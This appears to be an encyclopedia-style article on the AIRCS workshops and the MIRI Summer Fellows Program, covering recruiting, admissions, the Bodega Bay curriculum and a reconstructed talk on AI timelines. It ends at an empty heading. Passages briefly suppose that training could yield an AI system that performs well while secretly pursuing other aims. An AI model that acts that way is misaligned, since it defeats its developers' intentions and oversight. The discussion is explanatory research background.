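# The AI Risk for Computer Scientists Workshops and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program

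## The two organizations and the workshops they ran together

The AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops (AIRCS) and the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) were free residential programs in northern California that introduced programmers and mathematicians to AI alignment. Two Berkeley nonprofits ran them: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did alignment research, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning techniques. MSFP ran every summer from 2015 to 2019 and lasted two to three weeks. AIRCS workshops lasted about four days and ran several times a year from February 2018 until early 2020. The programs also helped MIRI get to know people it might want to hire.

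AI alignment is the problem of making capable AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. In *AI Summer Fellows Program Applications Open*, their call for applicants to the 2018 summer program, CFAR and MIRI made the problem harder by requiring that a system still do what its users want once it is much more capable than they are across a broad range of tasks. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, illustrated the difficulty with evolution in *2018 Update* (Soares 2018), a post on MIRI's strategy that several colleagues helped write. Natural selection favored whatever spread genes, but it produced people who want things that were merely correlated with spreading genes in the past, which is why they eat ice cream and use birth control. Gradient descent, the standard method of training AI systems, adjusts a system's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance.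 Soares feared that it might similarly produce a system that does well on its training task while internally aiming at something else. The analogy shows how this could happen, but not how likely it is.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up the arrival of AI. He came to think that very capable systems could be dangerous, and the institute turned to studying that danger. It took its present name in 2013. Its older line of alignment research, Agent Foundations, deals with what MIRI's researchers call embedded agency. Unlike a Go program, which stands outside the board it reasons about, a system acting in the real world is part of what it reasons about. It is smaller than its environment, it has to reason about itself, and its own parts may work against each other. Standard theories of rational choice don't describe such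 a reasoner well. Soares called the goal of this work "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but no longer confuses a good undergraduate.

CFAR began as a spin-off of MIRI. Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. The organization gained nonprofit status that July as the Feynman Foundation and became the Center for Applied Rationality in 2012. Salamon co-founded it with Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. Its standard workshop, called the mainline workshop, taught reasoning techniques to the general public and was not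 about AI. In December 2016 Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety.

The two organizations stayed close. In 2018 Salamon was president of CFAR and a member of MIRI's board, and Soares listed her among the people helping to run MIRI's recruiting events. In a year-end update, CFAR (2019) estimated that AIRCS had taken up roughly a third of its staff time since 2018, and that AIRCS and the summer program together made up about half of its workshop output.

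### Why MIRI wanted workshops

At the end of 2017, MIRI announced in its fundraiser that it aimed to add around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers (MIRI, 2017). It had previously planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and stay at that size.

The research had changed because MIRI was starting new projects that involved writing software to test its researchers' intuitions about alignment. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously only known how to speed up its work by adding an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now use excellent engineers from a variety of backgrounds. These recruits didn't need a doctorate, a machine learning background or research experience. This greatly widened the pool, but it also left MIRI with no obvious way of finding them. In its next fundraiser, MIRI (2018) explained that it generally hired for Agent Foundations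 from people it already knew through online forums, local discussion groups, visits and the summer program. MIRI would probably not meet a strong engineer at a technology company in any of these ways.

MIRI especially wanted to recruit functional programmers. One of its new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would let people build optimizing systems they could understand from the start. The researchers wanted to reason about their programs in terms of high-level abstractions, so they wrote much of their code in Haskell, a functional language. Programs in such a language consist largely of mathematical functions, which always return the same output for the same input, and Haskell's compiler checks that the pieces fit together before the program runs. Soares said his colleagues also used type theory, the theory behind those checks, to think about their code.

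In November 2018 MIRI (2018) announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, a prolific Haskell developer best known for popularizing lenses, a tool for accessing parts of larger data structures. In its 2019 fundraiser, MIRI (2019) credited Kmett's contacts among functional programmers and type theorists with helping its recruiting. Familiarity with Haskell was one attraction, and style of thinking was another. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the workshops' web page, names functional programmers as an example of a community whose way of thinking seemed to the organizers well suited to problems of AI risk.

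Another difficulty was that MIRI had largely stopped publishing. Under the policy Soares described in November 2018, MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. His reasons included that insights about alignment might also help others build more capable AI, and that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this with every new idea. The first cost he listed was that MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations. He promised to work hard to offset this loss and listed several ways for interested people to get to know MIRI, including an AIRCS workshop.

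MIRI probably started the workshops to find engineers rather than because of its secrecy policy, which seems to have made them more useful later. The first workshop took place only about two months after MIRI had published its hiring goal, and nine months before the post in which Soares still called the policy recent. The workshops also suited another problem Soares raised. He wrote that many people who encountered MIRI's outlook found it weird or silly, and that some of them changed their minds only after months or years of exposure. He suggested the workshops as one place to begin.

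It is harder to tell how much the workshops were meant for hiring and how much they were meant to serve the field, because MIRI described them both ways. Soares said that MIRI wanted only to make research progress, not to build up the field or persuade anyone. Yet he also described the scope of AIRCS as wider than hiring for MIRI, and a September update, MIRI (2018), had listed the workshops among programs meant both to serve MIRI's hiring goals and to increase the number of people doing alignment research. CFAR said more directly that it had designed AIRCS primarily to benefit MIRI's research programs, although the curriculum included other approaches and some graduates went to other organizations.

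MIRI came close to meeting its hiring goal. By December 2019 it had added eight research staff, including one on a six-month trial, and a ninth was due to join in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI said its hires and job trials typically came from the AIRCS workshops, and it expected to add around ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

### Chronology

The summer program came first. CFAR ran it for MIRI in July 2015 (July 7 to 26, according to Timelines Wiki). The organizers described it as a last-minute idea and said they would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They thought they could not have planned such a program a year earlier, when concern about AI risk was less respectable and had reached fewer mathematicians.

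In 2016 Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* explained a grant of about $1 million to CFAR and described the 2015 program as relatively successful at recruiting staff for MIRI. After finishing a separate evaluation of MIRI, however, Open Philanthropy substantially lowered its estimate of the value of recruiting for MIRI, though it remained quite unsure. The program ran again every summer through 2019, and was called the AI Summer Fellows Program in 2018.

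In September 2016 CFAR ran a one-off workshop called "CFAR for ML" (machine learning). It consisted of most of a standard CFAR workshop plus a final day of discussion about AI alignment. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, paid for it, and MIRI was not a co-organizer. It was not an early AIRCS workshop, although at least one attendee later thought it was, until an organizer corrected him.

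The grant was probably the $111,757 that Kumar (2016) described in *AI Researcher Anna Salamon*, on the institute's website. It was for CFAR to train 45 promising AI students in 2016 in the thinking skills most relevant to alignment. The funder, year and intended audience match, but the organizer who made the correction gave a cohort of 23, about half the number in the proposal. Kumar did not name the workshop, and Timelines Wiki leaves open whether the money went to the summer program instead. But the first summer program had ended before the institute paid out the grant in September 2015, and the proposal described a future workshop.

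MIRI and CFAR held the first AIRCS workshop in February 2018. In its September update, MIRI mentioned invite-only workshops for potential hires with strong engineering backgrounds but did not name them. By late November it was using the AIRCS name publicly and reported seven more workshops since February. Another eight followed in 2019. MIRI expected to run ten in 2020, but the last workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020, before the COVID-19 pandemic. MIRI later gave up the research program for which it had been recruiting. As of 2023, it was not actively planning more workshops but did not rule them out.

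### How the two series differed

Soares advised people who leaned toward mathematics and Agent Foundations to attend the summer program, and people who leaned toward computer science and the new projects to attend AIRCS. An organizer who answered applicants' questions online as "colm" (presumably Colm Ó Riain, MIRI's contact for the summer program) made the same distinction. The table combines their comparisons with details that MIRI and CFAR gave elsewhere.

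| | AIRCS | Summer Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| First and last editions | February 2018; early 2020 | July 2015; August 2019 |
| Length | Four to five days | 20 days in 2015, 18 in 2018, 16 in 2019 |
| Frequency | Eight workshops a year in 2018 and 2019 | Once a year |
| Places per edition | About 15 | 20 in 2017, 30 in 2018 |
| Main audience | Programmers and computer scientists, with some mathematicians and physicists | Mathematicians, with some computer scientists and programmers |
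| Emphasis | About half reasoning techniques, half alignment | Reasoning techniques, alignment and hands-on research, with more mathematics |
| MIRI research it fed | The new software projects | Agent Foundations |

The organizers gave different lengths for AIRCS. MIRI listed it as four days on the workshops' web page and 4.5 days in its 2019 fundraiser. Soares also wrote 4.5 days in 2018, and colm told applicants five. They were most likely counting the same event in different ways. Participants met at MIRI's office in Berkeley and traveled together to Bodega Bay, two hours away, so four days of program plus part of a day for arriving or leaving would account for all three figures.

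Sources differ on how often the workshops ran. MIRI's review of 2018 reported eight workshops that year, which agrees with its fundraiser, and the figure for 2019 was also eight. An organizer's estimate of about nine a year is close, particularly since the first year's eight all fell between February and November. But colm spoke of a workshop about once every two months, which would make only six a year and is best read as a loose description of the gaps between workshops. MIRI's yearly totals deserve more weight than either estimate because MIRI was reporting on events it had just held.

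The figure of about 15 participants also comes from an organizer, who said the groups were smaller than the one at "CFAR for ML" to allow more one-on-one conversation. With 16 workshops in 2018 and 2019 and at least one in early 2020, the series would have had roughly 250 places. This estimate is uncertain because it assumes that the groups stayed about the same size over two years in which the organizers were changing the workshops quickly.

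## How participants were found and chosen

At first, AIRCS was invite-only. In September 2018 MIRI was still telling anyone interested to email Buck Shlegeris, a researcher who also helped with its recruiting. Shlegeris had been a software engineer at PayPal and the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tested programmers' skills for employers. For much of the first year, then, participants were people MIRI had picked out as possible engineering hires, or people who had heard of the workshops and written to Shlegeris. By late 2018 anyone could apply, and MIRI was advertising for applicants in its newsletter and describing AIRCS as a series for technical people who wanted to think harder about alignment.

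### Applying to an AIRCS workshop

Applicants filled in a form on the workshops' web page. MIRI asked for people who were "technically adept" and keen to spend time thinking about AI risk, and said the organizers would then talk to applicants about their interests and availability. It didn't ask for a degree, a particular programming language or any knowledge of alignment. It also offered to pay for travel from anywhere in the world, so applicants didn't have to live near California.

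Shlegeris handled the intake. In a public question-and-answer session in November 2019, he said he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment or outreach. He taught classes and led discussions at the workshops, and he did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs, so he might screen a participant, teach them and interview them for a job. He thought the workshops were slightly misnamed, because they accepted some technical people who weren't computer scientists.

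Neither organization seems to have published the criteria that Shlegeris and his colleagues used after these conversations, but the workshops' aims give some indication of them. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), the organizers wanted to help participants work out whether and how to contribute to alignment, and to learn along the way whether they might want to join MIRI or another group. Someone undecided would have suited these aims well. Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, later wrote that she counted it as a good outcome when a participant realized AI safety wasn't a good fit for them.

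Salamon also said that some people attended several times over months or years while they got to know the field. The roughly 250 places in the series would therefore have gone to fewer than 250 different people.

Shlegeris also looked for people in person. He once led a five-day group trip along the East Coast of the United States to visit local effective altruism groups and meetups for readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many of its members worry about AI.) He listed the trip as part of his recruitment and outreach work but didn't say whether it brought anyone to a workshop.

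### Edward Kmett and the functional programmers

MIRI had a connection to the functional programming community through Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer it hired in 2018. MIRI (2018) announced that he would split his time between helping the research team grow and working on his own project, which was independent of MIRI's main research. He planned to create a new programming language and supporting tools that would make it easier to write very complex programs with known desirable properties. In the same announcement, MIRI invited other functional programmers to apply for jobs.

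In a comment written about 16 months after he started working with MIRI, Kmett estimated that he had been to eight to ten AIRCS workshops. There were eight workshops a year, so he had probably been to most of those held since he joined.

He said that he went partly to learn how to talk about AI safety. He was well known among functional programmers outside MIRI and worried that he would give them the wrong impression of it if he wasn't prepared enough. At the workshops he could improve his arguments and find out which ways of talking about AI safety, rationality and effective altruism worked with committed computer scientists and mathematicians. Some of the conversations he was preparing for may have brought in later participants, though he didn't describe himself as selecting anyone.

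Kmett's presence was probably an attraction in itself, even for programmers who were unsure about AI risk. One participant remembered him talking at length about Haskell and programming language theory, and found this extremely interesting even though it had nothing to do with AI. MIRI gave no figure for how many functional programmers came because of him. Kmett has since left MIRI and is now founder and chief technology officer of Positron AI, which develops AI hardware.

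### Coming through a job application

Some people who applied to work at MIRI were invited to AIRCS as part of the hiring process. The most detailed account of this route is Arthur Milchior's *AIRCS Workshop*, a blog post about his unsuccessful attempt to get an internship. Milchior had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, the study of abstract computing machines. In February 2019 he saw a Facebook post, shared by Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which Shlegeris urged every software engineer in effective altruism to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior was not a software engineer and not quite an effective altruist, but he decided to let MIRI judge whether he was suitable.

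He started with an online programming quiz from Triplebyte, which he found extremely easy. Then he had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher.

The first call was about his background and his interest in MIRI. He told the interviewer he wasn't convinced that MIRI's work was important. He argued that because MIRI raised money by persuading people that it was, it had an incentive to be persuasive whether or not its beliefs were true. The best evidence he could see in MIRI's favor was that the founders had believed in the problem at the start, when it wasn't clear that anyone would ever fund them. He assumed that saying this would end his application, but the interviewer didn't seem to mind.

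The second call covered programming and theoretical computer science. He completed a short programming exercise but got some of the other questions wrong, including one about Coq, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When the interviewer asked him to design a data structure, he gave a correct answer and knew how fast it would run in the worst case, but he couldn't prove it on the spot.

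MIRI then told him that it wanted to meet him at an AIRCS workshop before deciding. It also asked him to do a programming test, which took 14 hours over two days. MIRI paid him for the test, and two hours at its rate came to more than a PhD student in France earns in a day. Shlegeris later said that the rate was lower than a software contractor in the San Francisco Bay Area would earn, and that paying people for trial work was considered good practice.

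The order of these steps puzzled Milchior. He thought it would be cheaper to wait for the test result, because if he failed, MIRI would have invited him to California for nothing. Shlegeris answered that he had thought Milchior very likely to do well, and that Milchior had done well. The test therefore wasn't the main source of doubt.

Shlegeris was more worried about Milchior's background. He considered Milchior really smart and a good programmer, but Milchior knew less about AI safety than many of the people MIRI considered hiring. Before the workshop, Shlegeris guessed that Milchior wouldn't be a good fit for MIRI right away. He invited Milchior anyway because it would be very good if the guess was wrong, and because getting someone so able more involved in the field seemed worthwhile. He called the invitation a gamble. About half a week after the workshop, he told Milchior that MIRI wouldn't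 be going ahead for now, and he later confirmed that the workshop had made the difference.

This reasoning makes sense if a place at a workshop cost MIRI little compared with the value of a good engineer. It also matches what Shlegeris said about hiring in general. In November 2018 he expected MIRI to hire about ten engineers over the next year, but it hired around five. He came to think that MIRI should be pickier about technical skill, because small differences in ability made large differences to output in its kind of work. Its engineers also had to decide much of what to work on themselves, so they needed to understand the research as a whole. He also thought it was worth getting to know people fairly well before offering them a permanent job. Several days in the same house would help with this in a way that a programming test wouldn't.

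Shlegeris said that MIRI made its decisions case by case and had hired people who knew no Haskell, although knowing the language and some type theory made an applicant more likely to fit in. He encouraged people to apply even if they doubted they were suitable, since he thought that many good candidates didn't realize they were good. Such a broad appeal would also have produced many rejections. When someone in the same session asked about the unhappiness that competition for jobs and status caused among effective altruists, Shlegeris said that he felt really sad about it and didn't know what to do.

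Other applicants may have gone through different steps from Milchior's. He said that others at his workshop had also come in the hope of working at MIRI. They attended the same sessions as people who had come out of curiosity, which he found awkward. Neither MIRI nor CFAR seems to have said what share of participants came through job applications.

### Getting into the Summer Fellows Program

The summer program had a more conventional admissions process with fixed dates. In 2019 applications closed on March 31, and the organizers interviewed finalists between April 1 and April 17. Later that month they told applicants whether they had been accepted, rejected or waitlisted. Because the organizers interviewed only finalists, they must have turned some people down on the written application alone. The program began on August 9, which gave successful applicants more than three months to make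 arrangements.

The organizers wanted people with a serious interest in making technical progress on alignment. This was a higher bar than for AIRCS, where technical skill and an interest in the subject could be enough. Fellows also had to stay on site for the whole program and be largely free of distractions. The organizers said that, for example, major appointments in other cities or large academic or professional deadlines just after the program would rule someone out.

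Applicants in 2015 also had an admissions interview, but they got much less notice. One reader of the announcement pointed out that most people would already have made summer plans and that few could arrange three weeks away at short notice. An organizer agreed, and felt bad for people who had to choose between breaking their plans and waiting for a future program that might never happen, but the organizers thought it was better to get started than to wait a year.

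The same organizer reported that applications so far looked good in both number and quality. Another reader had doubted this, suspecting that the best candidates were the most likely to have other plans. The worry is reasonable, and the organizer gave no figures in reply that would help settle it. The late announcement must at least have favored people whose summers were still free.

### How many people applied

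MIRI published applicant numbers for two of the five summer programs. It received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the share of applicants who could get a place fell from 40% to less than 18%. MIRI called the 2018 pool extremely strong but didn't explain why applications had more than tripled.

These figures only approximate the acceptance rates. Some people probably turned down their offers, so the organizers probably accepted more applicants than they had places for. But MIRI's six summer interns also attended the 2018 program, and MIRI didn't say whether they counted toward the 30. If all six did, everyone else was competing for 24 places, enough for about 14% of applicants.

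MIRI and CFAR don't appear to have published applicant numbers or acceptance rates for AIRCS, so it's impossible to say whether it was more or less selective than the summer program.

### Who attended as a result

AIRCS participants shared technical ability much more than knowledge of alignment. Most of the people at Milchior's workshop were computer scientists, and most of the rest were mathematicians. The organizers' description of their audience also included physicists. A friend of Milchior's, the president of a French effective altruism organization, told him she had been invited even though her doctorate was in economics and she did no computer science. He didn't say whether she went.

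Their knowledge of the subject varied even more. One participant at Milchior's workshop was doing a PhD related to AI safety, and another knew the research well enough to cite particular papers in conversation. Others were entirely new to it, and some of these had come out of curiosity or to understand why effective altruists talked so much about AI. This variation is unsurprising, since the organizers didn't require prior knowledge and sometimes took a chance on people who lacked it, as they did with Milchior.

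The newcomers still weren't a random sample of programmers. They had usually heard of the workshops through MIRI, effective altruism or a community such as functional programmers, and had then chosen to spend several days on AI risk. Some had already applied for a job in the field, which makes it hard to tell how much the workshops influenced what participants did later.

The summer program probably attracted people at a different stage of their careers. An engineer with a full-time job could attend AIRCS by taking a few days off, but would have found it much harder to get away for two or three weeks with no deadlines at the end. Students and academics on their summer break must have found this easier.

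## What happened at an AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshop

### The house and the timetable

After the drive from Berkeley, participants arrived at a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay that CFAR also used for other programs. The house had views of the countryside and was half an hour's walk from the Pacific. Most people shared bedrooms, though MIRI said it could usually accommodate anyone who needed something different.

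Arthur Milchior, who came as an applicant for a MIRI internship, gave the fullest account of the timetable. He attended only one workshop, so others may have differed in the details, and he later found that he had misremembered some of what people said there.

Milchior stayed for five nights and four days. Sessions lasted about 70 minutes, with 20-minute breaks between them and longer breaks for lunch and dinner. Staff taught most sessions to a half, a third or a quarter of the roughly 15 participants at a time, or about four to eight people, and repeated each session until everyone had attended. Teaching a session to all four quarters took almost six hours, including breaks. The groups changed often, so everyone met everyone else.

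During some breaks, everyone spent two minutes tidying whatever was nearest to them. The workshop also included a trip to the beach, and MIRI said that evenings often involved games, a night hike or discussions on all kinds of topics.

Towards the end, participants could offer whatever they liked in two sessions. Milchior remembered some Haskell programming and a lecture on quantum circuits and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He offered to introduce people to Anki, a flashcard program, but nobody chose it over the alternatives. On the last night there was a party instead of classes.

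CFAR's staff had strong opinions about how to set up a house for conversation. One of them, Adam Scholl, recommended plenty of lamps, more food than people were likely to eat, and furniture arranged to encourage several small conversations rather than one big one. He said CFAR had learned this by informally trying things out and asking people what they preferred. It had not run formal experiments, which he thought would not be worth the time.

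### The reasoning exercises

CFAR described the curriculum as roughly half rationality material and half material about the alignment problem. The rationality half loosely resembled what CFAR taught elsewhere. Participants tried each technique on a real problem, either about AI or from their own lives. Milchior chose personal problems because he didn't know how to begin thinking about AI ones. He said instructors often ran out of time before they could help everyone.

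One technique was double crux, which is for two people who disagree. Each person looks for a crux, a belief that would change their mind about the original question if it turned out to be false. If they find a belief that is a crux for both, they can investigate it together instead of repeating their conclusions.

Milchior had a disagreement suited to double crux just after the class on it. He had been asking staff why they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks. One had followed machine learning closely and thought fewer than ten breakthroughs remained. Another thought progress was so fast that AGI was bound to arrive. Milchior replied that progress could be fast and still stop short of AGI. He was told that people would then get there by simulating a human brain.

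Milchior thought that either route might need fundamental discoveries that nobody would pay for. Companies would not want to fund decades of research without a return, especially if competitors could use the results. Universities had less and less money, and they expected professors to publish soon and often. By the end of the conversation, he realized he was much more pessimistic about the future of research than most of the staff.

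This belief could have served as a double crux with only some of the staff. Milchior would presumably have expected AGI sooner if convinced that someone would fund the research. A staff member who agreed that AGI needed expensive new science should have expected it later if convinced that nobody would pay for it. They could then have looked at who had paid for comparable discoveries. But someone who thought that companies only needed to improve their existing methods would have cared much less about funding for basic science, and would have needed a different crux, such as how difficult the last few breakthroughs were. Milchior didn't say that anyone changed their mind, and he wasn't sure whether the class had helped.

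Participants also learned to use what CFAR calls the inner simulator, the mind's ability to predict what will happen without reasoning it out. Someone with a plan imagines that it has failed and notices how surprised they feel. If they aren't very surprised, they ask themselves what probably went wrong, change the plan to prevent it and imagine the result again.

The psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin developed Focusing. A participant pays attention to a vague physical feeling, such as tightness in the chest, about some problem and tries descriptions of it until one seems to fit. CFAR's staff did something similar in their own meetings when they had a hunch that was hard to explain.

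The class on bucketing covered the mistake of treating several questions as one. Anna Salamon gave the example of a person losing their childhood religion. This person correctly concludes that God is not a good explanation of the fossil record, but also concludes that they may no longer treat their friends' lives as meaningful. The remedy is to answer each question separately. Similarly, someone might resist the idea that AI is dangerous because they assume they would then have to quit their job.

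Circling took up more time than Milchior expected. In a circle, people describe what they notice in themselves and in each other at that moment. For example, one person might guess that another feels defensive, and the other might answer that they feel righteous. Milchior's workshop had small-group circles on the first two days and a long circle for everyone on the third. The staff told participants that they wouldn't really learn what circling was, because circles could differ from each other as much as pieces of music do. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be talking about AI.

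Milchior thought the point of a circle was to be as honest as possible about his feelings, which was uncomfortable for somebody applying for a job. Shlegeris, who had invited him, called this a pretty bad description of circling and said he was sad it had come across that way.

### Why the staff taught rationality in an AI workshop

Salamon gave her reasons in a public Q&A that CFAR held in December 2019. She said CFAR might be better named the "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios". She used "singularity scenarios" to mean futures in which technology, especially AI, changes the world so radically that ordinary experience is a poor guide to it. She thought taking these scenarios seriously was typically more disorienting than losing a deeply held childhood religion.

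Salamon listed confusions she had seen several times in people new to the subject. Some no longer knew whether they could spend money or time on themselves when the whole future might be at stake. Others doubted whether ordinary moral rules still applied, or found it hard to take an interest in their friends' problems, which now seemed tiny. Some went to the beach with friends to avoid burnout, but couldn't remember how they used to enjoy being with them. She stressed that each confusion affected only a minority of people, and that those people often got over it.

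She also thought AI risk called for an unusual amount of explicit reasoning. In most of life, people can rely on what others already know, or try something and see whether it works, but neither is much help with a technology that doesn't exist yet. People therefore have to take seriously some arguments that are neither mathematical proofs nor well supported by experiment. Salamon had seen people then wonder whether they should take all sorts of other unsupported ideas seriously too.

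This partly answers Milchior's question of why CFAR used these techniques only for AI, when they might also help people face other frightening problems, such as global warming or poverty. In fact, CFAR taught many of them to the general public at its mainline workshops. But Salamon's argument about the lack of feedback applies less to global warming than to AI, because climate scientists can compare their predictions with measurements.

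Another CFAR staff member described a reasoning error that was extremely common at AIRCS but rare at CFAR's other workshops. Participants didn't fully understand that words can refer to things at different levels of abstraction. For example, someone may learn that a chess program only does arithmetic and conclude that it can't really be defending its queen, but both descriptions can be true. A person who makes this mistake will have trouble with questions about whether an AI system has goals. The staff member thought that *A Human's Guide to Words*, a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, often cleared up the confusion. They wanted to teach some of the engineers particular philosophical skills without turning them into philosophers.

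Salamon said the workshops also taught an explicit distinction between tacit knowledge, such as a hunch that a line of research is promising, and knowledge that someone can state and defend. One mistake was to treat hunches as worthless because nobody could yet put them into words. She thought the distinction had worked reasonably well at AIRCS as a way to combine CFAR's interest in intuition with the more explicit reasoning common among its early supporters.

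For similar reasons, circling was supposed to train people to imagine what someone else was feeling. According to the staff member who had noticed the problem with words, many promising people around CFAR were bad at this. Researchers often sense which questions are worth pursuing before they can say why, and imagining a colleague's excitement about a question may make it easier to find the reason for it.

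This is plausible, but CFAR had little evidence for it beyond its staff's experience. A critic in the question session asked why anyone should expect people in a circle to report their feelings reliably. He also doubted that learning to read feelings there would make someone better at it elsewhere. The staff member who replied agreed that CFAR would need to evaluate the practice further, and compared most of CFAR's knowledge to that of a trade, built up through practice and trial and error rather than rigorous tests.

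Salamon wanted the workshops to teach individuals, but she also treated them as "sandboxes" where the staff could try to create small, temporary research cultures and learn how people could work on alignment and still live normal lives. She hoped that what the staff learned would help MIRI and other long-term teams.

Milchior heard other explanations during the workshop. One was that the field needed a large surface of contact with many other subjects, as in a chemical reaction, because useful ideas might come from a subject that nobody had yet connected with AI safety. Another was that if the organizers ever needed a lot of help with alignment quickly, they would have a group of people to contact who already knew the basic ideas.

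### What the alignment sessions covered

MIRI listed three kinds of alignment topic: forecasting, different people's views of where the technical problems lie, and possible research paths. In an August newsletter, CFAR (2019) said the workshops gave computer scientists an overview of AI safety and a taste of research, whether or not they were already interested in it.

Participants needed an overview partly because researchers disagreed so much. Shlegeris said in November 2019 that at least half of the experts would think any newcomer's research direction was misguided. The workshops covered approaches from outside MIRI, including, according to CFAR, that of Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI.

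Christiano's proposal was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). It starts with a person and an AI assistant the person can trust. The person takes a question too hard for either of them alone, splits it into parts and gives the parts to several copies of the assistant. This step is called amplification because the team can do more than any of its members. In the distillation step, developers train a new assistant to give the team's answers quickly and on its own. The person then forms a new team with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats. If everything works, the assistants become steadily more capable while remaining trustworthy.

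For this to succeed, people must be able to break hard questions into easier ones, and small errors must not build up from round to round. The training must also not produce an assistant with some other aim, which is the problem Soares had illustrated with evolution. Shlegeris was especially worried about this last requirement. Speaking for himself rather than for MIRI, he said he expected ordinary machine learning to produce systems that nobody could interpret, and that techniques for inspecting them or making them more robust wouldn't be enough. He thought researchers needed a much clearer understanding of what they were building.

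Christiano was more optimistic, and thought there was at least a one-in-three chance that researchers could solve the alignment problem on paper in advance. He believed most of his disagreement with MIRI was about this question, and Shlegeris thought Christiano was probably right about the source of the disagreement. A programmer at a workshop who agreed with Christiano could reasonably look for work on existing machine learning methods, while one who agreed with Shlegeris had more reason to join MIRI.

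The staff tried not to frighten people. In one session, Salamon asked participants to list every reason thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea. They suggested that it might help someone build AGI sooner, and that some people would panic and become unable to do anything. When Milchior asked why there wasn't a lecture on how soon AGI might arrive, a MIRI researcher said they didn't want to be the one to explain to everyone why they were going to die in the next few decades.

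Milchior also came away thinking that Salamon had told participants not to discuss AI safety with anyone who hadn't asked to hear about it. Salamon said she usually followed such a rule herself but hadn't meant to impose it on anyone else. She thought people often found it easier and healthier to take in a difficult topic at their own pace.

One staff member suggested that Milchior next read the discussions on an online forum for alignment research and write down any ideas he had. After all the sessions, he still didn't know what he could concretely do to help.

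### Shlegeris's talk on AI timelines

In one forecasting session, a 70-minute talk, Shlegeris compared the computation done by brains and by machines. According to Milchior, he multiplied the number of neurons in a brain by how often they fire, and then by the number of living creatures. He compared the result with the number, speed and memory of computers. By this estimate, a supercomputer of the time should have been able to simulate a human, and a future one should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life.

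Milchior didn't report any of the figures, so what follows is a reconstruction from published estimates, and Shlegeris may have used different ones. For the brain, it uses numbers that Joseph Carlsmith gave in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. A human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, and a computer might need 1 to 100 arithmetic operations to reproduce the effect of each signal:

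10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 signals per second × 1 to 100 operations per signal = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

Summit, the fastest supercomputer in the TOP500 ranking of November 2019, performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in the ranking's standard test. This is slightly more than the top of the range, so these numbers support the first half of the argument. But the range is an estimate of the computation needed to do what a brain does, and a detailed simulation of the brain's biology could take far more.

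The second half is much harder to reproduce. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a simulation of 10²⁵ neurons, most of them in insects and other small animals, over a billion years of evolution. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit the billion years into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than real time:

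10²⁵ neurons × 10³ operations per second × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second

This is almost 10²⁰ times as fast as Summit. Even if supercomputers became ten times faster every five years, reaching that speed would take about a century. Shlegeris may have used more favorable figures or had a distant future in mind, or Milchior may have misremembered this part of the talk.

The comparison with evolution is still interesting because evolution produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. With enough computation, programmers might be able to do the same by trial and error. They might need much less computation than the calculation suggests, since they could select directly for intelligence and leave out most of the insects. But intelligence may have evolved only through extraordinary luck. However rarely it evolves, people would find themselves on a planet where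 it had, so their existence doesn't show that a second attempt would be likely to succeed.

Shlegeris told participants that the argument was all just words and asked them what was wrong with it, as he often did during the workshop. Milchior answered that a simulation would also have to include the brains' environments and their interactions with each other. Simulating these would require more computation, which the calculation above leaves out.

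He had a more basic objection that he kept to himself, partly because he thought it wouldn't help his job application. He used to teach programming, and the talk reminded him of students who asked why their program didn't work when he couldn't see why they had expected it to. Programs work because someone has planned them carefully. A fast enough computer doesn't explain how anyone would write the software, and even a very dedicated programmer couldn't get weeks of supercomputer time to debug it.

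Another talk at the same workshop, by David Dalrymple, gave some support to this objection. Dalrymple had tried to model the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with only 302 neurons. As Milchior understood it, the project failed because of technical limits on what the researchers could measure; computing power was not the main obstacle. Better tools were possible in theory, but nobody was interested in developing them. If scientists couldn't simulate 302 neurons, they were presumably much further from simulating a human brain than a count of operations would suggest. This counts against brain simulation as a quick route to AGI, but less against machine learning, which doesn't require copying a brain.

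Milchior wrote that, because Dalrymple had done this research before he learned about AI safety, it was good that nobody had built such a precise model. Dalrymple replied that he had never believed this and wished more neuroscientists were working on the problem. He had meant only that he now preferred to spend his time on work closer to AI safety. He thought research on simple nervous systems was weakly good for safety, because it might help people understand how artificial systems make decisions. Milchior accepted that he had probably misremembered the talk.

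### How the curriculum changed

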